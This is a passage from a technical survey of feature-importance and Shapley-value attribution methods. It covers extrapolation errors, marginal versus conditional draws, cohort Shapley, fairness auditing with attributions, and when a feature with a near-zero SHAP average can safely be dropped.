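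A simpler simulation shows why this happens in a forest. The outcome is x1 plus a little noise, x2 has no effect, the two features have a correlation of 0.9, and there are 200 training rows. Suppose a row has x1 = x2 = 0.9 and shuffling changes its x2 to 0.1. The expected outcome is still 0.9. But hardly any training rows are near (0.9, 0.1), and a decision tree predicts the average outcome of the training rows in the same leaf. If the tree reached that leaf by splitting on x1, its rows have high values of both features, and the prediction stays near 0.9. If it split on x2, which predicts the outcome almost as well, the rows have low values of both, and the prediction drops to about 0.1. The forest averages the two kinds of tree, so its error rises and x2 seems important.

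This explains why an irrelevant feature gets credit, but not why x1 and x2 both rise in the ranking when they affect the outcome equally. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou add that two correlated features jointly account for more of the variation in the outcome, so the trees split on them more often.

Neural networks have a different problem. When the researchers trained 100 networks on such data, their predictions varied much more from network to network in regions without data. An error in either direction increases the squared loss, so this instability also makes a feature seem more important.

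Some analysts choose features by repeatedly training a forest and discarding the least important feature. With the wrong ranking, they could keep both x1 and x2, which contain much the same information, and discard features that would have improved the predictions more.

### Remedies that need another model

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou recommend methods that keep every evaluation close to the model's training data. Each method requires at least one additional model.

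| Method | Procedure | Additional models per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional permutation | Draw x_j given the other features and evaluate the original f | One, for x_j |
| Drop and refit | Train again without x_j | One predictor |
| Permute and refit | Shuffle x_j, then train again | One predictor |
| Condition and refit | Draw x_j given the other features, then train again | One for x_j and one predictor |

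For ten features, refitting requires training ten more predictors, and the last method requires twenty more models in total. Ordinary permutation importance requires no additional models, which partly explains its popularity.

In the simulations, the four methods ranked the features in the same order. With squared error, they all estimate the same quantity up to a constant factor. That quantity is how much f varies, on average, when the other features are fixed and x_j takes only values that can occur with them. If x_j is highly correlated with another feature, it can vary only a little when that feature is fixed, so its importance is low. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou call this the compensation effect.

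In the coin example, all four methods give both features an importance of zero. If the analyst drops x1, the new model can use x2 and still predict perfectly. But if the analyst drops both, the best prediction is 1/2 for everyone, and the squared error rises from 0 to 1/4. An analyst who discarded every feature with zero importance would therefore lose all the information. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou suggest removing pairs of features together to detect such cases, though the number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 4,950 for 100 features.

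Refitting after an ordinary shuffle can also make useless features seem significant. The researchers added noise features that each had a correlation of 0.7 with one of the original ten features but contained no further information about the outcome. A test at the 5% level should find such features significant about 5% of the time. With permute-and-refit the rate was often much higher, especially when there were many noise features. Drawing the replacements from the correct conditional distribution brought it back to about 5%, so the researchers consider condition-and-refit the best of the four.

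They also compared methods on a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals with 14 features. Temperature ranked high under the forest's standard permutation importance but low under permute-and-refit. Nobody knows the correct ranking, so the comparison only shows that the choice of method affects the ranking. A low score after refitting may simply mean that other columns, such as the month, contain much of the same information.

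Another objection to refitting is that the new model is not the one that made the decision. Mase and colleagues argue that an explanation of why a bank refused a loan should use the model the bank deployed. Drop-and-refit measures whether a good predictor needs the feature, which is only weak evidence of how much the deployed model relied on it.

### Restricting the permutation

Borgonovo and colleagues keep the original model and change how the analyst generates new rows. They propose three strategies.

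One of them, called GCMR, first converts every feature to normal scores, so that a median value becomes 0 and a value at the 97.5th percentile becomes about 1.96. It then predicts feature j's score from the other features and shuffles only the prediction errors. Finally, it adds the shuffled errors to the predictions and converts the results back to the original units. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici had already suggested shuffling the errors, but doing so without normal scores can produce values outside the feature's range.

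GKnock uses the same scores but replaces the shuffled errors with knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that imitate their joint distribution. The remaining strategy builds on accumulated local effects (ALE). It divides a feature's range into short intervals, moves each row's value only between the two ends of its interval, and records how much the output changes.

Borgonovo and colleagues prove that GCMR's new rows have the same distribution as the original ones if the features have a Gaussian copula, which means that their normal scores have a joint normal distribution. GKnock has a similar guarantee. But unless some features are perfectly correlated, a joint normal distribution gives every combination of values a positive density, so this assumption makes every combination possible, even if some are extremely unlikely. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover one-hot codes or any other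 rule that forbids a combination outright.

The researchers repeated the ten-feature simulation, using the conditional importance under the true formula as the correct answer. The correct importance of x1 and x2 then falls from 0.167 when they are independent to 0.033 when their correlation is 0.9. GCMR and GKnock came close to these values for the linear regression and the neural network, but were less consistent for the forest.

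However, the conditional importance of 0.033 is lower than the unrestricted 0.167 because it measures only the information in x1 that x2 lacks, not because of extrapolation error. The linear regression's unrestricted importances were near 0.167 even with correlated features, as its coefficients imply. The neural network's importances also stayed near 0.167, unlike those of the network that Hooker, Mentch and Zhou trained, which suggests that the size of the extrapolation error depends on the network and how it is trained.

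One of the two ALE-based indices gave values far from the correct ones, which Borgonovo and colleagues attribute to extrapolation. The number of intervals would be enough to explain the error. For f = x1 with K equal intervals between 0 and 1, moving x1 across one interval changes the output by 1/K, and the index is 1/(2K²), which is 0.005 with 10 intervals and 0.00005 with 100. The other index divides each change by the length of the interval, and it gave x1 and x2 the same importance as x3, x4 and x5 at both correlations.

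The most striking results come from the Boston housing data, which describe 506 areas by 13 features. The best predictor was a linear regression that also included products of pairs of features, so the formula for linear models does not apply to it. Ordinary permutation gave the share of land zoned for large lots an importance of about 220. The variance of the house values is only 84, so shuffling that one column made the model much worse than predicting the average for every house. GCMR reduced the feature's importance to 0.72.

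Shapley attributions for the same model were just as strange. For one house with a predicted value of $6,000, the attribution to property tax was $448,000. The calculation included a prediction of about −$1 million.

Extrapolation affected the random forest much less on these data. A forest averages outcomes from the training set, so its predictions stay within the range of those outcomes, whereas products of features can become very large for unusual inputs. Predictions within this range can still be wrong, as the forest's errors in the ten-feature simulation show.

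GCMR and GKnock give very different values for large lots, 0.72 and 54 respectively. According to Borgonovo and colleagues' theory, the two should match if the features have a Gaussian copula and the model predicts perfectly. At least one of these conditions must fail badly enough to matter, so it is hard to say how much of the original 220 was extrapolation error.

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, object to conditional importance because it underestimates correlated features, which they consider just as serious a problem as extrapolation. In the model β1·x1 + β2·x2, raising x1 by one unit changes the output by β1 however strong the correlation, and this effect could become more visible if someone later controls the two features separately. Their measure adds up the effects of small changes in a feature along paths through the data. This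 produces a collection of curves, and the variance of the curves' values is the feature's importance. The method does not require refitting the model or modeling the feature distribution. In their experiments, its rankings agreed with those of marginal methods when the model extrapolated well and were more reliable when the model extrapolated poorly.

Small steps help when the population fills a narrow band around a curve, but not when the constraint is exact. Even the smallest change to DENS alone produces an impossible telescope image, and a one-hot column can't change by less than a whole category.

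### Using only observed rows

Cohort Shapley avoids new rows by averaging the outputs for similar observed rows. In the coin example it uses only (0,0) and (1,1), so it gives all three models the attributions (0.25, 0.25).

Mase and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three binary features, where the combination (1,1,0) is impossible and the other seven are equally common. The model x1·x2·(1 − x3) returns 1 for the impossible combination and 0 for all the others. Cohort Shapley gives every feature zero at the input (0,0,0), which is sensible because the model returns 0 for every possible input. Marginal attribution on the same seven rows gives 1/21 to x3 and −1/42 to each of the other two, because it also evaluates the model on the impossible combination.

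In their 2019 paper, Mase and colleagues applied both approaches to the Boston data, where no area has both a high crime rate and a large share of big lots. They trained an ensemble of trees and explained a predicted price of 28.38. Crime was the most important feature when the average of all areas served as a fixed baseline, but one of the least important under cohort Shapley. They trace crime's high score to one artificial input unlike any real area, for which the model predicted only 14.17. Their explanation is plausible, but the low score also depends on their definition of similarity. Few areas differed enough from this one in crime to leave the cohort, so learning the crime rate could hardly change the cohort's average.

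The opposite happened with the share of large lots. The model made little or no use of it, and its baseline attribution was zero, but cohort Shapley ranked it among the top three features. Areas with many large lots tend to have fewer poor residents, and the model did use that feature. Similarly, in the three-feature example, the impossible combination makes the features slightly dependent, and x3 gets an attribution of 0.03 even though the model, x1 − 2·x2, does not use x3.

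Cohort Shapley therefore cannot show what the model would do if one input changed. Mase and colleagues acknowledge that telling a loan applicant to change a feature the model does not use would be bad advice. The user also has to decide which values count as similar. Two strongly related features share their credit, which can make both look unimportant.

Cohort Shapley needs only a model's predictions, not the model itself. Mase and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using data on 5,278 Black and white defendants in Florida. Race was not an input to COMPAS, so a marginal attribution to it would be zero. With cohort Shapley, they found that race raised the prediction for every Black defendant and lowered it for every white defendant, relative to the average. These attributions reflect associations between race and the features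 COMPAS did use. Mase and colleagues caution in their 2019 paper that a large value for a protected feature does not by itself prove discrimination.

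## Should removed features be drawn independently of the known ones or conditionally on them?

If an analyst knew the population distribution exactly and could compute any average over it, there would be no sampling error, but marginal and conditional attributions would still differ, sometimes by a lot. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) explained a model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 variables, which they sorted into twelve groups. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk most according to their conditional method and lowered it most according to the marginal method.

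Some of this disagreement may come from estimation error, because Aas and colleagues had to approximate the conditional distributions. But the two attributions can have opposite signs even when both are exact.

### A linear model with correlated features

For a linear model f = b + Σ β_i x_i, the marginal attribution is simple. Feature i contributes β_i μ_i on average while it is unknown, where μ_i is its mean, and β_i x_i once it is known. The other features don't affect this difference, so it is the same in every order:

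φ_i = β_i (x_i − μ_i)

The conditional calculation also updates the expected values of the features that are still unknown. Each contributes β_j E[X_j | x_S], which changes as S grows. If the features are jointly normal, this expectation is a linear function of the known values. For two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r, the expected value of the unknown one is r times the value of the known one.

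Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, use the example f = x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 at the input (1,1,1), where each feature has mean 0 and variance 1. The marginal attributions are 1, 2 and 3. Now let x2 and x3 have correlation r, while x1 is independent of both. Then x1 still gets 1 under the conditional method, and the rest of the model has these expected values:

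| Known features | Expected value of 2x2 + 3x3 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Only x2 | 2 + 3r |
| Only x3 | 3 + 2r |
| Both | 5 |

Averaging over the two orders gives

φ_2 = ½ (2 + 3r) + ½ [5 − (3 + 2r)] = 2 + r/2

φ_3 = ½ (3 + 2r) + ½ [5 − (2 + 3r)] = 3 − r/2

With r = 0.8 the attributions are 2.4 and 2.6, and with r = 1 both are 2.5. Chen and colleagues describe this as correlation splitting the credit. That is only part of the story, since r = −0.8 gives 1.6 and 3.4, which are further apart than the marginal values. For any coefficients and input values, the same calculation gives

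φ_2 = β_2 x_2 + (r/2)(β_3 x_2 − β_2 x_3)

and φ_3 is β_3 x_3 minus the same correction. So if the model doesn't use x2 at all, x2 still gets (r/2) β_3 x_2.

The correction can also reverse a sign. Let β_2 = −1, β_3 = 3 and r = 0.8, with both features equal to 1. The marginal attributions are −1 and 3, and the conditional ones 0.6 and 1.4. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) suggests a medical reading of a similar case, in which x2 is the intensity of a treatment, x3 is the severity of the disease and the model predicts death. More treatment lowers the prediction for a patient whose severity stays the same, so the marginal attribution is negative. But patients who get intensive treatment tend to be very ill, so someone who learns only that a patient got it should expect a higher prediction, and the conditional attribution is positive. Both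 attributions describe the model correctly, and the dispute is over which one measures the treatment's contribution.

### The case for independent draws

Janzing and colleagues want to explain an algorithm's output. They treat the algorithm as a technical system whose inputs cause its output, and they distinguish these inputs from the person's true features. For example, a loan applicant has an income, and the bank's software has an income field. The field normally contains the applicant's true income, but a clerk could enter any other number without changing the applicant's debts or age, or the values recorded for them in the software.

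To measure what a field contributes, they argue, one should set it to its value and leave the other fields alone. Judea Pearl's theory of causation writes this as do(X_S = x_S), to distinguish setting a variable from observing it. The other fields then keep their usual joint distribution:

E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. The argument uses only the causal relation between the fields and the output, so it needs no assumptions about how income, debts and age affect each other in the world. For the same reason, the result is not a causal claim about the world. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* that a model that predicts drownings may respond to ice cream sales, though ice cream doesn't cause drownings.

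On this view, conditioning on a feature mixes its own influence on the output with that of correlated features. Conditioning on a high income also changes an applicant's expected debts and age, which account for part of the change in the expected output. This is how x2 gets credit in the example with two equal coins, even though the model f = x1 doesn't use it.

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, had already argued for independent draws with the example of a moving company. Its hiring software receives each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated with each other and with the hiring decisions. The software approves 20% of the women. When an analyst replaces every woman's gender with a random value, the number of approvals doesn't change. Replacing lifting ability in the same way increases the hiring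 of women by 20%. The analyst can conclude that the software relies on lifting ability. This matters in a discrimination case because a company may be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

Datta and colleagues then trained models to predict income from US census data, with and without gender as an input. For logistic regression, the correlation between gender and the prediction was 0.218 with gender included and 0.215 without it. Their marginal measure of gender's influence fell from 0.036 to exactly 0, as its definition guarantees when gender is not an input. The correlation hardly changed, so it cannot show whether a model uses gender as an input. But removing gender also did little to change how the predictions differed between men and women, which is what supporters of the conditional method care about.

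In one of their numerical experiments, Janzing and colleagues picked four features at random from 10,299 rows of smartphone sensor data, fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three, and repeated this 1,000 times. They took β_i (x_i − μ_i) as the correct attribution and found that marginal values came closer to it than conditional ones. This result was guaranteed, because that formula is the marginal value for a linear model. Aas and colleagues took the conditional values as correct in their simulations and got the opposite result. They warned that marginal values can be very wrong even for a linear model. Neither set of experiments can settle which definition is right, because both groups assumed an answer when they chose which values to count as correct.

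The usual objection to independent draws is that they produce combinations of features that no person could have. One reply is that the attribution describes how the software responds to entries in its fields, which need not match a real person's features. The software accepts any combination of entries, and its output for a pregnant man is as much a fact about it as any other output. The marginal attribution is therefore well defined, but this doesn't show that an applicant's explanation should depend on such outputs.

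### The case for conditional draws

Frye and colleagues start with the inputs a model will actually receive. These lie on what they call the data manifold, the part of the input space where the features are consistent with one another. If the features obey an exact constraint, a programmer can use it to rewrite the model without changing its output on any of these inputs. Suppose an applicant's sex can be worked out from the other features. The programmer removes the sex field and has the model compute sex from those features instead. The marginal attribution to sex is now zero, but every applicant gets the same prediction as before, so any discrimination continues.

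They conclude from this that models with the same outputs on all real inputs should get the same explanation. Conditional attributions have this property, unlike marginal ones, as the coin example showed.

They tested the argument on census data with a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then trained the network further, with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network agreed with the old one on 98.5% of the data. The marginal attribution to sex, averaged over the data, dropped to zero, but the conditional attributions for the two networks were similar.

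This is good evidence that a marginal attribution can drop to zero while the predictions for people hardly change. Someone who agrees with Janzing and colleagues can reply that the zero is correct, because the new network no longer responds to the sex field. The remaining 1.5% could matter too, for example if most of them were women whose predictions improved.

The premise about equal outputs does not justify the conditional expectation in particular, because Cohort Shapley and any other average over possible inputs also satisfy it. Aas and colleagues choose the conditional expectation because they want v(S) to be close to f(x) when only the features in S are known, and E[f(X) | x_S] is the guess with the lowest expected squared error. A marginal average is a worse guess because it does not use the information that the known features give about the others. A conditional attribution then measures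 how much the best guess changes when a feature becomes known, averaged over all orders in which the features can become known.

With conditional draws, a feature the model never uses can get credit because it can still help someone guess the output. Aas and colleagues don't quite accept this consequence. In an appendix, they write that giving a nonzero value to a feature with no influence on the prediction would be "very odd", and they list the dummy axiom among the advantages of Shapley values. But with their value function v, the axiom holds only as a statement about v, so a consistent defence of conditional draws has to give it up as a requirement on the model f.

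Conditional attributions have a further attraction for anyone interested in the outcome itself. If f is the best predictor E[Y | X], then

E[f(X) | x_S] = E[Y | x_S]

because averaging the best predictions over everyone who shares x_S gives the average outcome among those people. The attributions then describe how the features predict Y, and they are the same for every model that reaches this optimum. Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data with a random forest that predicts whether someone has taken LSD from ten yes-or-no questions about other drugs. They trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of the questions and divided the gains in accuracy by the Shapley formula. The results agreed with the conditional attributions for the original forest, averaged over the data.

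Frye and colleagues also constructed a test in which they knew in advance what the explanation should be. Each of 10,000 rows has 20 features. In 99% of the rows, a coin toss gives 0 or 1 and every feature is a noisy copy of the result. In the other 1%, the first five features are noisy copies of the opposite result. A model that had to detect these outliers did so with 100% accuracy. They counted an explanation as correct if the first five features got the five largest attributions. A quarter of the marginal explanations failed with minimal noise, and two-thirds failed with the most noise they tried. The conditional method failed far less often.

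The marginal method fails here because copying values between rows produces new outliers. If the known features come from a row of zeros and the replacements from a row of ones, the model correctly flags the mixed row. An ordinary feature such as x7 can then get credit for conflicting with values that were never in the original row. This credit accurately describes how the model responds to mixed rows, but it doesn't explain why the original row is unusual.

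### Why no attribution can satisfy both sides

The marginal side requires that unused features get zero credit, while the conditional side requires that models that agree on every possible input get the same explanation. The coin example shows that these requirements can't both be met if attributions must also add up to f(x) minus the average output.

The models f = x1 and g = x2 both return 1 at the input (1,1) and have an average output of 1/2, so each model's attributions must sum to 1/2. Under the first requirement, all of this goes to x1 for f and to x2 for g. But f and g agree on both possible inputs, so under the second requirement their attributions must be the same. This contradiction doesn't depend on the Shapley formula, and no choice of value function can remove it.

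If every combination of feature values is possible, two models that agree on all possible inputs are the same function, so the contradiction disappears. The conflict remains in practice because models can agree for nearly everyone and still get very different marginal attributions, as the census networks do.

Researchers have looked for a compromise between the two approaches. Yeh and colleagues, for example, worry about an image classifier that tends to output "dog" whenever many random pixels are black. A method that blacks out pixels would let this quirk influence the explanation of every picture of a dog. They therefore multiply the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that unrealistic inputs have little effect on the explanation.

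Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that attributions computed on the product of the model and the data density explain that product rather than the model. Their counterexample has two independent standard normal features and the model f = exp(x1²/2). The density contains the factor exp(−x1²/2), which cancels the model. The product therefore depends only on x2, and x1 gets an attribution of zero although it is the only feature the model uses.

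Blöbaum and Minorics had defended marginal draws in the 2019 paper with Janzing. In the later paper they still regard intervention as the right way to fix a feature, but they accept that a model's behaviour away from the data may be irrelevant in practice. Their proposal is to draw the unknown features independently and then discard every combination outside a chosen region Z:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z]

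In the coin example, with Z containing only the two possible inputs, this gives the same result as conditioning. Once x2 = 1 is known, only (1,1) remains, so x2 gets an attribution of 1/4 for the model f = x1.

The result can depend heavily on which inputs the analyst includes in Z. Suppose (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 0.45, and (0,1) and (1,0) each have probability 0.05. If Z includes all four combinations, the method is the same as the marginal one and x2 gets 0. If the analyst excludes the two rare combinations as unrealistic, x2 gets 0.25. The conditional attribution is 0.2 and requires no such decision. Taufiq and colleagues suggest training a classifier to determine which inputs are realistic, but then x2's credit depends on the classifier's threshold.

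### Doubts about Shapley values under either choice

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between marginal and conditional draws a catch-22. They cite an attack by Slack and others as evidence against marginal draws. The attack used models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones that a SHAP program generates, so the attributions made the models look fair.

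Apart from the difficulty of estimating conditional draws, critics' main objection to them is that adding a redundant feature changes the other features' attributions. Take the model f = A·B, where A and B are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At (1,1), each has a Shapley value of 3/8. If we add C, an exact copy of B, the model's predictions stay the same, but A's attribution rises to 5/12, while B and C get 1/6 each. A adds 1/2 to the expected prediction if B's value is already known and only 1/4 if it isn't. With C present, A comes after B or its copy in two-thirds of the possible feature orders instead of half.

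If B is an applicant's sex and C is a perfect proxy for it, an auditor using conditional attributions will report 3/8 for sex if they leave C out of the feature list and 1/6 if they include it. With marginal attributions, if the model doesn't use C, adding it changes nothing for the other features: C gets zero, and A and B each keep their 3/8.

Kumar and colleagues also raise objections that apply when all features are independent and the two methods agree. If a model multiplies d independent features with mean zero, v(S) is zero unless S contains every feature, so each feature gets f(x)/d. At the input (10, 0.1), the product is 1 and both features get 1/2, though one value is a hundred times the other. In another example, f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. Someone with x = 1 has the highest possible score, 2, while the average is 0, so x gets an attribution of 2. This person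 might infer that a larger x would help, but any change would lower the score.

They conclude that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general measure of feature importance, and recommend methods designed for specific uses. Their last example supports this recommendation more than it supports abandoning Shapley values. The attribution of 2 correctly measures how far the score is above average. It is misleading only if read as advice, and no choice of distribution would fix that.

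### Attributions for a purpose

Chen and colleagues reply in the 2020 paper that each method suits certain purposes. They describe marginal attributions as true to the model and conditional ones as true to the data. Sarpong and Commey similarly say that a marginal attribution concerns how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to its baseline value, while a conditional one concerns how the expected prediction changes when someone observes the feature.

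Chen and colleagues first illustrate the difference with health survey data on 25,535 Americans. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, which was also available, so its marginal attribution was zero. When they included it as a fifth feature in the conditional calculation, it got credit and the other features became relatively less important, probably in large part because body mass index is closely related to waist circumference. A doctor who wants to know which measurements are informative about the predicted risk might welcome this result, but a programmer looking for an error in the model would be examining a feature the model doesn't use.

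In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a lending website, to predict whether a borrower would default. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, then set up to ten of them to their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

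This result follows mathematically because the log odds in a logistic regression are linear in the features. Setting feature i to its mean lowers the log odds by β_i (x_i − μ_i), which is the marginal attribution, so no other ranking can do better on this test. The experiment does show that conditional attributions are a poor guide for someone who wants to change the model's output, since following them can mean changing a feature that has no effect on it. But the test assumes that an applicant can change one feature without affecting the rest. Someone who takes a second job to raise their income may also change their employment record, and nobody can change their age.

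For the third experiment, the researchers used gene activity data from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 activities plus noise. They then trained a lasso on the data and ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions, once using marginal attributions and once using conditional ones. Both rankings found more of the 40 genes than a random order would, and the conditional ranking found more than the marginal one at each position in the list.

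The difference arises because the lasso, given two genes with correlated activity, may keep one and give the other a coefficient of zero. If the discarded gene is the one that matters, a marginal attribution also gives it zero, while a conditional attribution gives it a share of the credit. But conditional attributions also give credit to irrelevant genes correlated with useful ones, so their advantage may not carry over to data with other patterns of correlation.

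Changing the model worked about as well as changing the attribution. An elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, tends to spread weight over correlated features. Its marginal attributions found more of the 40 genes than the lasso's did. Fitting the elastic net took seconds on a laptop, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

Chen and colleagues consider marginal attributions the better choice for most uses of explainable AI, where the aim is to explain the model itself. Calling conditional attributions "true to the data" also overstates what they show when the model is poor. If a model returns the same number for everyone, all its conditional attributions are zero, however strongly the features predict the outcome. The attributions describe how the features relate to the predictions, which matches how they relate to the outcome only when the predictions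 are good.

### Credit for an unused protected feature

Both sides appeal to fairness. Suppose the moving company's software uses only lifting ability and approves 20% of women and 40% of men. If equal numbers of women and men apply, the average approval rate is 30%. In a conditional calculation with these two features, a woman's gender lowers the expected approval rate from 30% to 20% if it is added first, and changes nothing if lifting ability is already known. Averaging the two orders gives every woman's gender an attribution of −5 percentage points. Datta and colleagues would call this a false alarm, since the software doesn't use gender and the company may have a good reason to test lifting ability.

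Suppose the software instead uses the applicant's shopping history, which has no connection with the job but often reveals gender. With the same approval rates, the conditional attribution to gender is again −5 points, but now it indicates a real problem. The marginal attribution is zero in both cases, which is reassuring in the first but dangerous in the second. Neither method can distinguish a job requirement from a proxy, because that depends on what the job involves. *Null importance* (2026) stresses that the interpretation of a zero depends entirely on the value function, so an auditor who sees a zero for gender also has to know which method produced it.

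Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional attributions to detect a model's hidden reliance on a protected feature, but add that simpler tools, such as correlations, can also do this. In the hiring example, the −5 points are half the difference between the women's approval rate and the average, so the auditor could compare the approval rates directly.

Marginal methods can help an auditor find proxies if the auditor explains the gap between groups instead of individual predictions. Datta and colleagues randomised one input at a time and measured how much the difference between men's and women's outcomes changed. In their census model, marital status had the greatest influence on this difference, ahead of sex itself. The auditor can then investigate marital status, though someone still has to decide whether using it is acceptable.

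Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, looks for unequal treatment in the attributions to all the features together. The method trains a second model to predict a person's protected group from the Shapley values for the original model's prediction about them. If the second model does better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the original model treats the groups differently, even if their average outcomes are equal. This can expose a model that favours women on one feature and penalises them by the same amount on another. But it would also flag the moving company's lifting test, because the attributions to lifting ability would help predict an applicant's gender.

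## Does a zero attribution show that the model ignores a feature?

Marginal attributions satisfy the dummy axiom, so a feature the model never uses gets zero. Analysts often reason in the other direction and treat a feature with a zero or very small attribution as one the model can do without. A zero for a single input is weak evidence of this. In a linear model, for example, any feature at its average value gets zero. Analysts therefore compute the attributions for many rows and average their absolute values:

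average attribution of feature i = E |φ_i(X)|

The documentation for SHAP's *bar plot* defines a feature's global importance this way. Some researchers then drop the features with the lowest averages. In *Interpretable Machine Learning to Predict Metformin-Induced Vitamin B12 Deficiency*, Salhi, Yazidi and colleagues (2026) trained an ensemble of trees on 205 diabetes patients and kept the 36 of 50 variables whose average was above zero. Probably no tree had split on the other 14, in which case dropping them did no harm. In *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predicted recovery after a stroke and excluded variables with an average below 0.30.

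*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) lists ten scientific papers that use these averages. Most focus on the features with the highest averages, and the researchers are cautious about dropping the rest. But no theorem had shown that dropping them was safe, and it isn't safe for marginal attributions.

### No credit for the feature that matters

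The counterexample by Bhattacharjee and colleagues has two features, x1 and x2, and the possible inputs form a ring. Two points on opposite sides of the ring can have the same x2 but different x1, and in some of these pairs the model's output differs between the two points. The model therefore depends on x1 even among possible inputs, yet the marginal attribution to x1 is zero at every point on the ring.

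This is possible because the marginal method combines the x1 of one point with the x2 of another, which usually gives a point off the ring. The model's outputs there can cancel the effect of x1 on the ring. Attributions are linear in the model's outputs, so the researchers used a linear program to find suitable outputs. It required x1's attribution to be zero on the ring and maximised the difference between the outputs at two points with the same x2.

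A smaller example can be checked by hand. Suppose the only possible inputs are (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), all equally common, and the model is f = x1(1 − 4x2²). Its outputs are as follows, with impossible inputs in brackets.

| | x1 = −1 | x1 = 0 | x1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 = 1 | (3) | 0 | (−3) |
| x2 = 0 | −1 | (0) | 1 |
| x2 = −1 | (3) | 0 | (−3) |

On all four possible inputs, the output equals x1. Now take the input (1,0). If only x1 is known, the replacement for x2 is 0 half the time and 1 or −1 otherwise, so the average output is ½·1 + ½·(−3) = −1. If only x2 is known, the positive and negative outputs cancel and the average is 0, which is also the average with nothing known. The attributions are

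φ_1 = ½ (−1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = 0

φ_2 = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ [1 − (−1)] = 1

At (−1,0) the attributions to x1 and x2 are 0 and −1, and at the other two inputs both are zero. The average attribution is therefore 0 for x1 and 1/2 for x2. An analyst who dropped x1 would keep only x2, which is useless for predicting the output. The conditional method assigns the full attribution to x1 here, because x1 = 1 occurs only with x2 = 0.

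A trained model is unlikely to produce this exact cancellation by accident. If the output is c instead of −3 at (1,1) and (1,−1), and −c at the corresponding inputs with x1 = −1, the attribution to x1 at (1,0) is (3 + c)/4. This is zero only if c = −3, so the model's outputs on impossible inputs must be three times as large as any output on real inputs and have the opposite sign. A random forest trained on these data could not produce such outputs, because its predictions stay between −1 and 1. But with c = −1 the average attribution would be only half of what it is for the model f = x1, so an analyst who uses a cutoff could drop a feature because of a partial cancellation.

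### Including the impossible combinations

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose looking at the attributions for impossible inputs too. They use the product distribution, which draws every feature independently, and call it the extended distribution. Its support is called the extended support. In the small example, this adds the four corners and the centre of the table, and x1 gets an attribution of −2 at (1,1).

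Their Theorem 6 states that a feature's marginal attribution is zero everywhere on the extended support if and only if the model's output there can be computed without that feature. This holds whether the replacement values come from the original or the extended distribution.

With two features, the proof takes only a few lines. If φ_1 is zero everywhere, the Shapley formula gives

f(x1, x2) = v({2}) − v({1}) + v(∅)

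Here v({2}) depends only on x2 and v({1}) only on x1. Averaging both sides of the equation over x2 with x1 fixed gives v({1}) on the left and a constant minus v({1}) on the right. So v({1}) is constant, and f depends only on x2. The averaging step uses the equation at every combination of x1 and x2, including impossible ones, so the proof fails if the attribution is zero only on real inputs.

For more features, the researchers split the Shapley formula into the average of v(S) over subsets that include feature i, minus the average over subsets that don't. The second average never depends on x_i. If the attribution is zero everywhere, the two averages are equal, so the first doesn't depend on x_i either. The researchers then need to recover f from the first average without using x_i. That average includes f itself with weight 1/d, so they have to show that the other terms can't cancel it.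 This is difficult because, when features are dependent, averaging over one group and then another can give a different result from averaging in the opposite order. They use a theorem about Lie algebras, which describe operations whose order matters, to write the averaging operation for each subset as a triangular matrix with only zeros and ones on the diagonal. The matrix for the first average then has at least 1/d in every diagonal position, so it has an inverse, which recovers f.

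### How small is small enough?

In practice few averages are exactly zero. Theorem 11 covers a model whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, when both the rows to be explained and the replacements come from the extended distribution. If feature i has an average attribution of at most ε, there is a function g that doesn't use the feature and satisfies

E*[(f − g)²] < d²ε

where E* is the mean over the extended distribution. This bound is often too weak to be useful. Someone who always guesses 1/2 has a squared error of at most 1/4, so the bound adds nothing unless ε is below 1/(4d²). That is 0.0025 with 10 features and 0.0001 with 50.

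A different argument gives a better bound. Features are independent under the extended distribution, so v(S) is the conditional mean of f given x_S, and its variance can't fall when another feature becomes known. If we multiply φ_i by f and average, each term in the Shapley formula becomes the increase in variance when feature i joins S. None of these terms is negative, so they can't cancel. The term in which all the other features are already known has weight 1/d, and the increase there is exactly the error from dropping feature i. Because φ_i averages zero and f is never more than 1/2 away from 1/2, this gives

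(1/d) E*[(f − g)²] ≤ E*[f φ_i] ≤ ε/2

The error is therefore at most dε/2, which is informative for averages below 0.05 with 10 features and below 0.01 with 50.

### Shuffling every column

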